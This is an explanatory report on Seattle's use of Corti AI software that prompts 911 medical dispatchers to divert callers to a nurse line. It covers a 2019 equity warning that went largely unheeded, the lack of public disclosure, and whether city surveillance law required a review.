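# The Seattle Fire Department's AI on 911 medical calls and the equity warning of 2019

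## How a medical 911 call is handled in Seattle, and what the AI does

When someone in Seattle calls 911 with a medical problem, Seattle Fire Department dispatchers question the caller and decide what help to send. Since December 2023, software from Corti, a Danish health care AI company, has analyzed these calls as they happen. When the software classifies a problem as minor, it displays a message suggesting that the dispatcher transfer the caller to a nurse in Texas instead of sending an ambulance straight away.

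The system drew little attention until June 2026, when Beekman (2026) described it in the Seattle Times article *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*. Five months later, the newspaper reported that a city technology officer had warned the Fire Department in 2019 about the equity risks of such a system, and that the officer's recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere". The Daily Chronicle also ran the story, as *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026).

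| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Fire Department and Corti sign a data-sharing agreement; the technology officer warns the department |
| February 8, 2022 | The nurse line opens |
| December 2023 | Dispatchers begin to receive AI prompts during live calls |
| June 14, 2026 | The Seattle Times reports on the AI |
| September 2026 | A City Council committee questions Fire Department officials about the AI and the nurse line |
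| November 2026 | The Seattle Times reports on the 2019 warning |

### From the 911 center to the dispatcher

Someone who dials 911 in Seattle first reaches the 911 Communications Center, which belongs to the city's Community Assisted Response and Engagement (CARE) Department. Call takers answer in under 15 seconds on average, according to the Seattle CARE Department's *911 Communications Center*. The call taker identifies the type of emergency. The center handles police matters itself. For a medical problem, the call taker brings the Fire Department onto the line, and a Fire Department dispatcher asks the medical questions.

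According to the Seattle CARE Department's *How 9-1-1 Works*, call takers can add a language interpreter, and deaf or hard-of-hearing callers can text 911 or use a teletypewriter, a machine that sends typed text over a phone line. These arrangements help a human dispatcher, but software that analyzes the sound and wording of speech has less of the caller's own speech to work from when an interpreter speaks for them.

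The dispatcher sits in a separate call center, the Fire Alarm Center. Every dispatcher is a firefighter and certified emergency medical technician (EMT) with at least five years of firefighting experience and more than 1,000 hours of extra training, according to the Seattle Fire Department's *Annual Report 2023*. The national standard calls for dispatch centers to assign a unit within 60 seconds of answering the phone for 90% of their most serious calls. Seattle did so for 51% in 2023, and the live prompts began only near the end of that year.

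### What the dispatcher can send

Emergency services divide medical help into two levels. EMTs give basic life support, which includes cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and shocks from a defibrillator. Paramedics, who have more training, give advanced life support, such as putting a breathing tube down a patient's windpipe. On a basic call, the dispatcher sends a fire engine, a ladder truck or an aid car (the department's own EMT vehicle). If the patient needs advanced care, a paramedic unit goes as well. The department counted 66,336 basic responses and 16,407 advanced ones in 2023.

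The Fire Department's paramedic service, Medic One, dates from 1970, according to the Seattle Fire Department's *About Firefighting*, and its red ambulances take most patients who need advanced life support to the hospital. White ambulances from American Medical Response (AMR), a private company under contract to the city, handle most of the basic transports, according to Beekman's *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*. The department sends its own crew to acute calls, and that crew may hand the patient to AMR at the scene. For less acute calls, the dispatcher may send only AMR. The company makes roughly 50,000 ambulance responses a year in the city, according to Beekman's *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle’s 911 call triage under scrutiny*.

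Since February 2022, the dispatcher has also been able to hold off sending anyone and pass the caller to the nurse line, officially called the Nurse Navigation Program. The city created it because Seattle received 44% more low-level medical calls in 2021 than in 2017, and AMR, short of staff after the COVID-19 pandemic, was arriving late to many of its patients. A caller with a sore throat or a stomachache could tie up an ambulance that someone else needed more. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins gave the council committee much the same explanation in September 2026, citing limited units and a "rapidly rising call load", according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026).

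At launch, the Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected dispatchers to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year. They transferred about 8,000 in 2025.

### What the nurse can do

The nurse holds a Washington State license but works from a call center outside Dallas, which AMR's parent company, Global Medical Response, operates. After asking about symptoms, the nurse can:

- advise the caller on self-care;
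- arrange a virtual visit with an emergency physician;
- direct the caller to a clinic or an urgent care center, and order an Uber to get there;
- send the caller to a hospital emergency room, by ride-share car or by ambulance.

If a nurse decides that a case is urgent after all, the nurse can return the caller to the Fire Department's dispatchers. City and AMR representatives described this to Beekman as an important safeguard, though AMR also said that such returns are rare. They could be rare because dispatchers seldom transfer urgent cases to nurses, or because nurses seldom recognize the urgent cases they receive.

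Most callers the nurses assess still go to the hospital, although the program's publicity stressed clinics and telemedicine. AMR reports that in 2024 nurses sent 59% of the callers they assessed to emergency rooms by ambulance and another 14% by ride-share. AMR pays for the rides and says nurses order them only for patients who agree. Abdominal pain, leg pain and anxiety were among the most common complaints on the ride-share trips, according to Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* (2026).

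Most callers transferred to the nurse line still get an ambulance, but a second person has to order it after a second round of questions, and it is exempt from the arrival-time standards that apply to AMR's other ambulances. If the patient gets worse, the caller has no direct way to tell the nurse line and can only dial 911 again.

### What the AI adds

Corti supplies the Fire Department with call-taking software, which guides dispatchers through the questions, and a separate AI that analyzes what people say on the call. Fire officials rebuilt their call-taking process around a custom version of the software in about 2019, and the department moved to a newer release, Triage 2.0, in 2023. At first the department used the AI only on finished calls, as a quality check. Human reviewers can review only a small percentage of the recordings, and Assistant Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that the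 AI could quickly check more of them to see whether dispatchers were "asking the right questions every time".

The software went into live use in December 2023 and runs on every medical call. If its analysis marks a call as suitable for the nurse line, a prompt appears on the dispatcher's screen, and the dispatcher either transfers the caller or carries on as before. Officials have described no role for the software in most of the questions a dispatcher faces, such as whether to send paramedics or which fire engine is closest. Lombard said that dispatchers who ignore a prompt face no penalty and that the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority". A Corti spokesperson likewise said that a trained dispatcher makes every determination.

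The department said it wanted the AI to make responses more consistent. Some dispatchers transfer callers more readily than others, so two people with the same complaint can get different responses depending on who answers. A prompt that applies the same test to every call could in principle reduce those differences.

It is less clear what the test consists of. Scoggins, the fire chief, gave the fullest public description at the September hearing. He said the message can appear in response to the caller's choice of words and to "the pace, the tone, the tenor", as quoted by Beekman in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. The 2019 data-sharing agreement also describes an application that would "analyze voices, listen for intonation, filter background noises". But that application was still in development four years before the live prompts, and Scoggins's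 answer to the committee was not a technical specification.

If the software uses only words, an accent can cause errors mainly when the speech recognizer writes down the wrong word. If it also scores pace and tone, then even with a perfect transcript, a caller who stammers, speaks slowly because of a disability, or stays calm while in serious trouble could get a different result from someone who used the same words.

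Corti also uses Seattle's calls to train the system it provides to the Fire Department. The company says that it does not own the data and may not use it to train models for other customers. Callers are not told that an AI is on the line. The department's 2023 annual report lists a new "Artificial Intelligence tool for Nurse Navigation" that "helps dispatchers select the most appropriate resources" among the year's achievements. The entry does not mention that software analyzes every medical call.

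At a symposium in 2025, Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, said the next step was to turn on the AI for "higher-acuity calls", meaning more serious ones.

### What the department has not disclosed, and the cost

Neither the Fire Department nor Corti has disclosed which model produces the prompts, the confidence threshold for showing one, or how often the model is wrong. Whoever set the threshold had to choose between two kinds of error. A low threshold produces many prompts, so the software misses few minor calls but mistakenly flags more of the serious ones. Raising it reduces those mistaken flags but causes the software to miss more minor calls. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold, and changing the threshold can affect what happens to callers even if the model stays the same.

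Lombard told Beekman in 2026 that the department had no metrics to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers. Officials could not explain how they were measuring its success or describe their current contracts with Corti. In September they told the council committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the program's effectiveness, but they did not immediately give details.

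The city pays Corti about $260,000 a year. The department could not provide a detailed accounting, so it is unclear how much pays for the prompts and how much, if any, pays for the call-taking software that dispatchers would need anyway.

### Two kinds of error, and who bears them

The software can fail a caller in two ways. A *wrong prompt* is a nurse-line prompt on a call that needed an ambulance. For example, a man having a heart attack might tell the dispatcher that he has bad indigestion, and the word "indigestion" could trigger the prompt. A *missed prompt* occurs when the software gives no nurse-line prompt on a call that the nurse line could have handled, such as one about a sprained finger.

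A wrong prompt can do much more harm than a missed one. If the AI misses a prompt, the dispatcher can still transfer the caller unaided, as dispatchers did for nearly two years before the AI went live. At worst, an ambulance goes to someone who didn't need it and is unavailable to others for a while. A wrong prompt can deprive someone of an ambulance they would otherwise have got, or delay it, if the dispatcher accepts the prompt and the nurse misses the danger or recognizes it late. Dispatchers are free to overrule the AI, but how much this protects callers depends on how often they overrule wrong prompts under time pressure.

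*Equity risk* is the chance that the system serves some groups of callers worse than others. The technology officer knew of research on AI and bias by race and gender, according to The Daily Chronicle's reprint; FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) lists accents, disabilities and race as the concerns in the 2019 warning. A system can have this risk even when its overall error rate is low. In an invented example, 10,000 callers all need an ambulance, and 1,000 of them speak with an accent that the software handles badly. If wrong prompts occur on 4% of those 1,000 calls and 1% of the rest, the total is 130 wrong prompts, or 1.3%. Because this overall rate is close to the majority's 1%, errors have to be counted separately for each group to show that one group's rate is four times as high.

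Dispatchers also mishear accents and misjudge people, so the fair comparison for the software is a dispatcher working without prompts. The software could reduce unequal treatment if it makes fewer of these mistakes than dispatchers do, but if it makes the same ones, a prompt may confirm a dispatcher's error instead of correcting it.

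## The 2019 warning and what the documents show was done about it

In 2019, a technology officer in Seattle's city government warned the Fire Department that experimenting with AI on 911 medical calls would pose equity risks, according to Beekman's November 2026 article, which The Daily Chronicle reprinted. The research she knew of had found that AI can perpetuate or worsen existing bias, for instance by race or gender, and she feared the effect on life-or-death decisions. She recommended ways to reduce the risk, including that the department plan to share details with the public.

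FireRescue1, which describes the document as a memo, also names accents and disabilities. An accent or a speech disability changes how a call sounds, so the software may get the caller's words wrong even if its training examples were fair. Bias by race or gender can also come from the examples. If dispatchers had for years taken chest pain less seriously in women than in men, software trained on their decisions would learn to do the same, even if it got every word right.

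That would perpetuate an existing bias, which could grow if the prompts changed dispatchers' decisions. In an invented example, dispatchers working alone transfer 10% of men and 15% of women with the same complaint to a nurse. Software trained on those calls produces transfer prompts in roughly the same proportions. Some dispatchers who would have sent an ambulance now follow the prompt, so the rates rise to 12% and 18%. If the software is then trained on the new calls, its training data contains a gap of six percentage points instead of five.

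The officer was probably not thinking of the nurse line, which opened more than two years after she wrote. The live prompts came almost two years after that. Corti's early tests on Seattle calls were about cardiac arrest, where the software is meant to alert a dispatcher to a danger. If no alert appears for a caller with a strong accent, the dispatcher still asks the usual questions and may recognize the arrest unaided. A wrong nurse-line prompt suggests less help than the caller needs, so in that respect the department ended up with a riskier use of AI than the one Corti was testing around the time of the warning. But most calls that draw a nurse-line prompt presumably involve minor problems, while any unrecognized cardiac arrest can kill.

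### Where the word "ignored" comes from

The accounts published in November 2026 differ in how much they claim, and in who is making the claim.

| Where the wording appears | Wording | Whose claim it is |
|---|---|---|
| Beekman's text, in The Daily Chronicle | The recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere" | The reporter's |
| Headline in The Daily Chronicle | The concerns "went ignored" | The headline writer's |
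| Headline in FireRescue1 | "Tech officer: Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings" | The officer's, according to the site |
| Summary in FireRescue1 | The memo "went unaddressed" | The site's |

Headline writers put a name or title before a colon to attribute a statement to that person, so FireRescue1's editors presented "ignored" as the officer's own charge. Their summary of the article, however, does not quote her. FireRescue1's sister site EMS1 ran the same headline and summary, so the two sites count as one source for the attribution. The officer may well have told Beekman that the department ignored her, but the headline is weak evidence of it because editors have to compress a long article into a few words.

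Beekman's phrase describes only the result, while "ignored" would imply that officials received the advice and paid no attention to it. Officials could have read the memo and rejected it, or started on some of the measures and dropped them when staff changed or the pandemic arrived. "Apparently" marks the statement as an inference, and "almost" allows that the advice may have had some effect.

The slow rollout is one possible sign, though a weak one, that someone acted on the officer's 2019 advice. For about four years, by the department's account, it ran Corti's AI only on finished calls, where a mistake could not change what help a caller received. The department told Beekman in 2026 that it had taken a conservative approach to using AI on live calls, and the dates fit. But caution about live calls is normal in an emergency service, and the officials' explanation in June, as Beekman reported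 it, did not mention the 2019 warning.

Her recommendation about the public is easier to check, because sharing details with the public leaves traces.

### The first tests and the data-sharing agreement

According to a company report that Beekman cites, Corti began listening to Seattle calls before the pandemic to test whether its software could detect signs of cardiac arrest. Danish research had suggested that the software could do this faster than dispatchers, though with more false alarms.

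In 2019 the department and Corti signed a data-sharing agreement that gave the company access to recorded or live calls. The agreement describes Corti's product as still under development. "Using machine learning, the application trains itself by listening to actual calls," it states, calling access to 911 calls "critical" for building the "knowledge base". In machine learning, engineers give software many examples, and it adjusts itself until its output fits them, so they do not have to write every rule. According to the agreement, the application would "identify important factors" in this way.

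This method is relevant to the officer's concern because a group that makes 1% of the calls supplies about 1% of the examples, so the software has less chance to learn how its members describe an emergency. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the software's overall error rate may not show it.

The department had about four years to act on the advice before live prompts began, whether the 2019 warning came before or after the signature that year.

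The city had a process for reviewing new technology at the time. In the City of Seattle's *Surveillance Usage Review for 2019*, auditors counted 710 requests to the city's Privacy Office for privacy reviews that year, 288 of them for technologies or projects that fell within the process. These led to two changes to the city's master list of surveillance technologies, both involving police software for extracting data from phones and computers. The totals do not show whether anyone submitted Corti for a privacy review, but if someone did, the review did not put Corti on the master list that year. The next section discusses the legal question of whether the software belonged there.

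### Who may learn from Seattle's calls

The 2019 agreement is also hard to reconcile with Corti's statement that it is not allowed to use Seattle's calls to train models for other customers. Beekman reported in September that the Fire Department had said the same.

In 2019 Corti was using calls to develop an application, and it has since sold AI to other emergency services and health care providers. If what the software learned in Seattle became part of a core model that Corti later adapted for other buyers, those buyers benefited from Seattle's calls even if Corti never fed a Seattle recording into their systems. If Corti instead trained a separate model for each customer from the start, other buyers did not benefit in this way. The company's statement is consistent with either arrangement. Determining which is true would require Corti's training records and the contract terms, which fire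 officials have been unable to describe.

Lombard, the assistant chief, said that patients' confidential information was not at risk. Jevan Hutson, a privacy attorney who directs a technology law clinic at the University of Washington, told Beekman that 911 calls have long been semipublic, since people can obtain the city's recordings with medical details removed. Hutson thought AI complicated the matter. Someone who accepts being recorded may not expect a company to use the recording to build a product.

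Training on local calls could also help with equity. A system trained on thousands of Seattle calls should handle the accents common in Seattle better than one trained only in Copenhagen. The department could measure any improvement by comparing the software's errors for each group of callers before and after local training.

### Four years of finished calls

The department used the AI only for quality checks from about 2019, when its call-taking process was rebuilt, until the first live prompts. Boston's Emergency Medical Services department has used it similarly, according to the company.

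This period was a good time for Seattle to look for the problem the officer had raised. The department could have run the software on recorded calls without showing dispatchers the results, then compared each result with what the ambulance crew or the hospital eventually found. Sorting the errors by patient group would have shown whether the software served some callers worse, and the test would not have put any patient at risk. Recordings are not labeled by accent, so someone would have had to listen to a sample and classify it, but medical records could have supplied some other traits.

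The department has published no such comparison. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Beekman that research has shown AI can treat people differently by race, gender and socioeconomic class. "I have no idea how they've taken that into account," she said of the Fire Department. She said this months before the newspaper reported on the 2019 warning, which raised two of the same traits.

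### The dispute over when live use began

Corti's chief executive has written that dispatch systems "in cities like Seattle" have included AI since 2019, "providing real-time, data-driven support". Lombard says the department did not use AI during live calls until December 2023, and then only in connection with the nurse line.

Much of the disagreement could come from loose wording. Corti's call-taking software guides dispatchers through their questions during the call, so it does provide real-time support, and a chief executive might describe the whole product as AI. The claim could also come from the early cardiac arrest tests, although software that listens during a test does not necessarily show dispatchers anything.

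More evidence supports the department's date. The 2019 agreement describes an application that Corti was still developing, and the department's annual report for 2023 lists the AI tool for the nurse line among that year's achievements. But each side has a reason to slant its account. Corti has promoted its Seattle work while trying to expand in the United States, and a long record of live use helps its marketing. The department has been answering critical questions since 2026 and is now "downplaying AI's role", in Beekman's words. Software logs showing what appeared on dispatchers' screens between 2019 and 2023 would establish which date is correct.

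If the chief executive's account were literally true, AI would have been advising the department's dispatchers in 2019, the year of the officer's warning, and the public would have gone about seven years without being told. By the department's account, that period was about two and a half years.

### What the department and Corti made public

Some information about the live prompts was public. Besides the entry in the 2023 annual report, Corti issued a news release in 2024 in which Sayre, the department's medical director, praised its "cutting-edge technology and real-time prompting". In a promotional video from the same year, the lead dispatcher, Hilton Almond, called Corti "more than just an AI solution we use". Sayre spoke about the prompts at a symposium in 2025. That year the department also gave tours and demonstrations of Corti's technology to visitors from the Coast Guard, Dallas,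 Alaska and Taiwan, according to an annual report that Beekman cites.

A fire official from Taiwan could get a demonstration, while a Seattle resident calling about chest pain did not know that software was monitoring the call. Promotional material of this kind reaches people who buy or study dispatch technology. A resident who already knew Corti's name could have found some of it by searching.

The city came closer to telling the general public in September 2025, when Bruce Harrell, then mayor, announced a citywide AI plan. Sundberg (2025), in *Harrell Pledges Seattle Will Be AI Leader, Plan Fuzzy on Details*, reported that the city had run 42 AI pilots, of which 18 were complete and 24 ongoing. Corti was among the completed pilots. Sundberg listed two purposes for the Fire Department's tests, audio analysis of "non-emergency calls" and "Public Safety Triaging, Documentation, Quality Improvement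 & Training".

By then the software had been analyzing every 911 medical call for about 21 months. "Completed" may have meant that the trial was over and the department had adopted the product, but readers could easily think the department had stopped using it. "Non-emergency calls" is also misleading. The phrase fits the calls that the software flags, since the prompts are meant for minor problems, but to find those calls the software has to listen to every medical call, including those about heart attacks.

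The list therefore disclosed that the Fire Department had tested a Corti product for triage, but not that the AI was still in use, that it listened to emergencies, or that it could prompt a dispatcher to transfer a caller to a nurse. It is hard to count this as the detail-sharing plan the officer had recommended six years earlier.

Alongside Harrell's plan, the city also adopted an AI policy that requires employees to complete a racial equity toolkit before they use AI in a new way. The toolkit is a structured assessment of how a decision affects different racial groups. The requirement resembles the precaution the officer wanted, but it came after the prompts were already routine. Sundberg noted at the time that it was unclear how the rules would work in practice.

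### Confirmation in May 2026 and the department's reply

The Seattle Times started asking about AI on 911 calls around March 2026. In late May, the Fire Department confirmed to Beekman that it had used the technology without telling callers and without any public review. The department's website had no notice about it either.

This admission is the best evidence on whether officials followed the recommendation to share details with the public, because it came from the department itself. They did not follow that part of the officer's advice before or during the first two years of live prompts.

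Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that anyone wrongly diverted from 911 "has a right to know how it happened". Disclosure could also help the city find errors, because callers can't complain about the software if they don't know it prompted their transfer. If the software produced more wrong prompts for callers with a particular accent, each caller would see only a dispatcher's decision, and the city would have no pattern of complaints to investigate.

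A page on the department's website or a public meeting before the launch could have told people about the AI without lengthening any call. There is a reasonable argument against announcing it during the call itself, because dispatchers work against the clock and someone whose father has stopped breathing should not have to sit through a notice about software. The notice would also give callers little choice, since, as Calo observed, people call 911 because they have to.

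The department has mainly replied that people remain in charge. Lombard said so in June, and Beekman reported that Scoggins repeated it to the council committee in September. Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed that approach. The reply addresses the fear that a machine decides who gets an ambulance. But the officer raised an at least partly different concern, that the software might give dispatchers worse advice about some groups of callers than about others. Allowing dispatchers to reject prompts does not make the prompts more accurate for those groups.

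Scoggins and Lombard made these statements in June and September, before the newspaper reported on the 2019 warning, so they were responding to general criticism of the AI rather than to the officer's warning. Since the November report, experts have called for the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation is complete, according to FireRescue1.

Katie Wilson, who became mayor in January 2026, wrote in a document released on May 4 that the city's use of AI requires "a careful analysis of privacy and bias". A spokesperson for Wilson told Beekman that the administration would also develop a way to assess AI uses that the city had "previously authorized". Those assessments could eventually cover the prompts.

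### A different Corti product gets a public assessment

Lombard told Beekman in June that the department would be open about its use of AI from then on. He gave the example of a planned note-taking tool for firefighters on medical calls, which he said the department was putting "through the whole city process".

The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated August 31, covers Corti Assistant, an app that transcribes conversations between patients and the EMTs or paramedics treating them. A large language model then picks out medically relevant details, and the EMT checks them before copying them into the patient's record. The department scheduled a pilot of at least six months, starting in August. The assessment does not cover the nurse-line prompts.

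For this app, the department has done much of what it did not do for the 911 calls:

| | Nurse-line prompts | Note-taking app |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the person speaking | None | The crew tells the patient before starting, where the patient's condition allows |
| Chance to refuse | None | The crew does not use the app if the patient objects |
| Training on the data | Corti trains the Fire Department's own system on the calls | The department says Corti does not train on data entered in the app |
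| Published assessment | None before live use | Dated the month the pilot was due to start |

The comparison is a little unfair to the dispatchers, because a crew in a patient's living room can explain an app more easily than a dispatcher can in the first minute of a call, though some of the crew's patients are unconscious. That difficulty doesn't apply to the published assessment, which requires nothing of the caller. The department describes the note-taking app as a system that makes recommendations and "cannot act without human intervention", and it describes the nurse-line prompts in much the same way.

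The notice to patients is also flawed, because it conflicts with other parts of the same assessment. Under the suggested wording, the crew assures the patient that nobody will store or access the information outside the official medical record. But the Seattle Fire Department says elsewhere that Corti hosts the transcripts in its own cloud until they are deleted under the agreed schedule, and that Corti employees may look at data with the department's permission, for example to fix a fault.

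The assessment contains little about equity. The department acknowledges that transcription software and language models can produce inaccurate records, and that such errors can be "life impacting" in health care. It relies on EMTs to catch the errors. It does not examine whether the app makes more errors for patients of a particular race or those with particular accents or disabilities.

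## Whether city law required a public review

The Fire Department's assessment of the note-taking app ended with a published document. Seattle's surveillance ordinance, chapter 14.18 of the municipal code, sets up a more demanding review, in which a department must hold public meetings and win the City Council's approval before acquiring a technology. Beekman reported in June 2026 that the AI on 911 calls had never gone through that review.

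Whether city law required a public review depends on whether Corti's software counts as surveillance technology. The wording of the ordinance and several of the city's other decisions support requiring a review of the live prompts. The city's best argument against a review is that the software is meant to sort calls, not to watch people.

### What the ordinance covers

Seattle first regulated surveillance equipment, such as drones and cameras, in 2013. In 2017 the council rewrote the law to include software, partly because of public concern about tools the police had acquired to monitor social media. Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 125376* (2017) defines surveillance technology as any device or software "designed or primarily intended to be used for the purpose of surveillance". To surveil is to "observe or analyze" how identifiable people move, behave or act, if doing so could reasonably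 be expected to raise concerns about racial equity, social justice, civil liberties, or free speech and association.

The law has a number of exemptions and exceptions, many of them for cameras. These could matter for 911 calls:

- information that a person "knowingly and voluntarily consented to provide", such as personal details submitted to get a city service;
- information from people who had a clear chance to opt out;
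- technology that monitors only city employees at work;
- technology acquired in an emergency to prevent death or serious injury.

The emergency exception does not fit a permanent 911 system, because the department has to stop using the technology once the particular danger has passed.

Under the ordinance, acquiring a technology includes borrowing it, developing it or getting it for free, so the Fire Department could have acquired Corti's AI in 2019 even if it paid nothing for the early tests. The law also applies when a department has an outside company run the technology on the city's behalf.

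### The steps of a review

1. City staff submit a screening form before they acquire any new nonstandard technology. Officials decide in writing whether it is surveillance technology, and the chief technology officer sends the council a list of these decisions every quarter.
2. If it is, the department writes a surveillance impact report. This public document covers what the technology does, who gets the data, how long they keep it and what it costs. It also has to address possible harm to communities of color and other marginalized groups, with a plan to reduce it. A racial equity toolkit in each report supplies the questions, according to the City of Seattle.
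3. The department holds at least one community meeting, announced in several languages, and answers the public's comments in writing.
4. The Community Surveillance Working Group, an advisory body that joined the process after 2017, assesses the effects on privacy and civil liberties.
5. The council votes on whether to approve the technology and the terms of the report.
6. The City Auditor checks each year whether the department is keeping to those terms. For police technology, the Inspector General for Public Safety does this.

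Only one of the 105 requests the Privacy Office received between April and June 2026 led to a new impact report, according to Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026).

If officials decide in writing at the first step that a technology is not surveillance, the department may rely on that decision unless the council overrules it, which the council can do at any time. Such a decision on Corti would have put the Fire Department within the law even if the officials had misread the definition. The department's explanation, as reported by news outlets, rests on its own opinion of the software and does not mention a written decision. If none exists, the department skipped the screening, which would be a failure whatever the outcome would have been.

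The chief technology officer must order a department that violates the ordinance to stop using the technology. Anyone injured by a violation can sue after giving the city 90 days to fix the problem, but the ordinance provides only for court orders and declarations. A caller harmed by a wrong prompt might sue under the ordinance to stop the city from using the software, but would need another law to get compensation.

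### Finished calls and live prompts

The definition fits the live prompts better than the earlier checks of finished calls.

| Part of the test | Checks of finished calls | Live prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Is it software? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it observe or analyze behavior or actions? | Probably. It analyzes both sides of a conversation, mainly to judge the dispatcher | Yes. It analyzes the caller's words and, by the fire chief's account, pace and tone |
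| Can someone identify the people? | Usually, from names, addresses and voices | Usually, for the same reasons |
| Is it likely to raise equity concerns? | Less so, because the call is over | Yes, because it can change what help a caller gets |
| Is surveillance its main purpose? | Disputed | Disputed |
| Does the consent exemption apply? | Disputed | Disputed |
| Does it monitor only city employees? | Arguable | No |

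For finished calls, the department could say that it was monitoring its own dispatchers. The word "only" makes that argument difficult, because the software has to analyze what the caller said to judge whether a dispatcher asked the right question. Corti also used the calls to develop its product, which is unrelated to supervising employees.

The city has also reviewed a simpler system, the police department's 911 Logging Recorder, which gives staff access to stored phone and radio recordings from the 911 center. The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* includes the recorder. If a system for playing back recordings needed an impact report, software that analyzes them would seem to need one too.

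Even if the checks of finished calls needed no review, the live prompts may still have needed one. The ordinance requires an updated impact report when an approved technology gains materially new surveillance capabilities. Corti's AI had no approved report to update, but the reason for the rule applies to it. It was a good time to screen the software again when it went from grading past conversations to influencing who got an ambulance.

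### The case that the ordinance does not apply

The only explanation attributed to the department comes from The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*. The article says a spokesperson told the technology site GeekWire that Corti is not surveillance technology because it does not store call audio or identify individual callers. The article is a weak source for an official legal position because it credits GeekWire with an investigation that GeekWire credits to The Seattle Times, and it quotes the ordinance in words that do not appear in the 2017 text.

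If the spokesperson did give those reasons, they are weak. The definition covers people who are "identifiable", whether or not anyone identifies them, and it does not require storage. The Fire Department planned to use drones to send live video to commanders at emergencies. It said it would not record the video or use it to identify specific people, but in the second quarter of 2026 Seattle Information Technology still classed the drones as surveillance technology under that definition, the only new case that quarter.

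The argument from purpose is better. On the city's screening form, reviewers judge whether a technology's "primary purpose" is to observe or analyze people in a way that raises concerns. Corti's software analyzes callers, but as a means of deciding where to send a call. Reviewers used the form to clear Pocketalk, an AI translation app that also processes what people say. A year earlier they had cleared Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can draw on employees' documents, according to Seattle Information Technology's *Q2 2025 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025). An official who used the form to review Corti's AI could have cleared it in good faith.

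Once the reviewers had decided that Pocketalk's main purpose was not surveillance, they marked the question about harm to disadvantaged groups as not applicable. But the ordinance requires the process for deciding what counts as surveillance to take such harm into account. A tool that serves some callers worse than others could pass this screening without anyone checking for that problem.

The city could also argue that 911 callers consent to providing their information. Someone who calls 911 and describes chest pain is submitting personal information to get a city service, which is close to the ordinance's own example. Read literally, the exemption requires that the person agreed to provide the information, not that they agreed to every later use of it, so it could still cover a caller who knew nothing about the AI.

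### The case that it does

Jevan Hutson, the University of Washington privacy attorney, told Beekman, "I don't know how you escape a surveillance review."

Part of the definition is whether concerns about racial equity are reasonably likely. The 2019 warning had already raised such concerns. Although it came before the nurse line existed, it is good evidence that a reasonable person would have them.

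The purpose argument also conflicts with the city's earlier choices. The register of adopted impact reports includes roadside devices that detect passing phones to measure traffic speeds, and a scope that the electric utility uses to read meters it cannot reach. Timing traffic and reading meters are ordinary city work, much like sorting medical calls. The translation app and the office assistant are poor comparisons in one respect, because people generally know when they are using them, while Seattle's callers did not know about the AI.

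*Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, argued that disclosure would not have helped because callers cannot meaningfully consent during a 911 call. That may be right ethically, but it goes too far as a reading of the ordinance. If nobody could consent during an emergency, the exemption would not cover even the address a caller gives so that an ambulance can find them.

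Garcia and Jones (2022), of the City Auditor's office, gave a narrower reply in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*. They concluded that, in the Fire Department's records of medical calls, the exemption covers what callers say about themselves but not what they say about someone else, because that person has not agreed to anything. When a woman calls about her unconscious husband, nearly all the medical information is about him. The auditors also thought the exemption should not cover comments that dispatchers add without a person's knowledge. Corti's classification of a problem as minor resembles such a comment, since the caller does not provide it or know that it exists.

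These points make the case for reviewing the live prompts stronger than the case against it, mainly because the AI handles so many calls that people make for someone else. No court ruling or council vote has settled the question, and an honest official could apply the purpose test and disagree.

### What happened when the dispatch software went through a review

The closest comparison to Corti's AI is computer-aided dispatch (CAD), software in the same call center that recommends which fire engines or medical crews to send, based on the caller's location and reported problem. The Fire Department has used it since 2003. Like Corti's AI, CAD advises a dispatcher, who makes the decision. Unlike CAD, the nurse-line prompt suggests holding off on sending anyone.

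The city reviewed CAD as existing technology because it predated the ordinance. The Fire Department's impact report dates from 2019, the year the department signed the data-sharing agreement with Corti and received the warning, so it knew the review process well at the time. The council approved the continued use of CAD in March 2021, and the auditors published their review in September 2022.

The CAD precedent is open to question because officials in the Fire Department and the city's technology department told the auditors that most of CAD perhaps should not count as surveillance. Garcia and Jones declined to decide and recommended that the two departments settle the question with the City Attorney's Office. They warned that separating exempt information from the rest might take too much work to be feasible. If the officials were right, the city had been overcautious with CAD and did not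 have to treat Corti's AI the same way. But until someone resolved the question, CAD remained an example of dispatch software that had gone through a full review.

That review brought out a good deal that the public did not learn about Corti's AI before the newspaper began asking:

| Subject | Computer-aided dispatch | Corti's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives data | A published list, including AMR, county emergency services and a hospital | No published list |
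| How long the city keeps data | Everything since 2003, contrary to state and city retention rules | Not published |
| Annual cost | $201,675 for maintenance and licensing in 2021, against $151,380 in the impact report | No detailed accounting, even in 2026 |
| Measures of equity | Three, named by the department at the council's request | None published |
| Questions from the public | 22 issues, 18 of them answered by the end of the audit | No public comment process |

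A member of the public asked whether the city's contract with AMR, which sees CAD data in real time, had rules for handling that data. The auditors read the contract and found none. Another person noticed call-recording servers on a technical diagram and asked which calls the Fire Department was recording, and whether that system needed its own review. The Fire Department said it would have to check with the technology department. People would probably have asked similar questions about a diagram showing a Danish company's AI attached to the phone lines.

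The auditors made 19 recommendations, and the department fully accepted 17 and partly accepted the other two. The auditors found no sign that CAD had affected anyone's civil liberties. Corti does not appear on their list of outside bodies that receive CAD data, although by then the company's software was guiding dispatchers through calls in the same center. The audit covered only CAD, so a product used alongside it could go unexamined if it was outside the review process.

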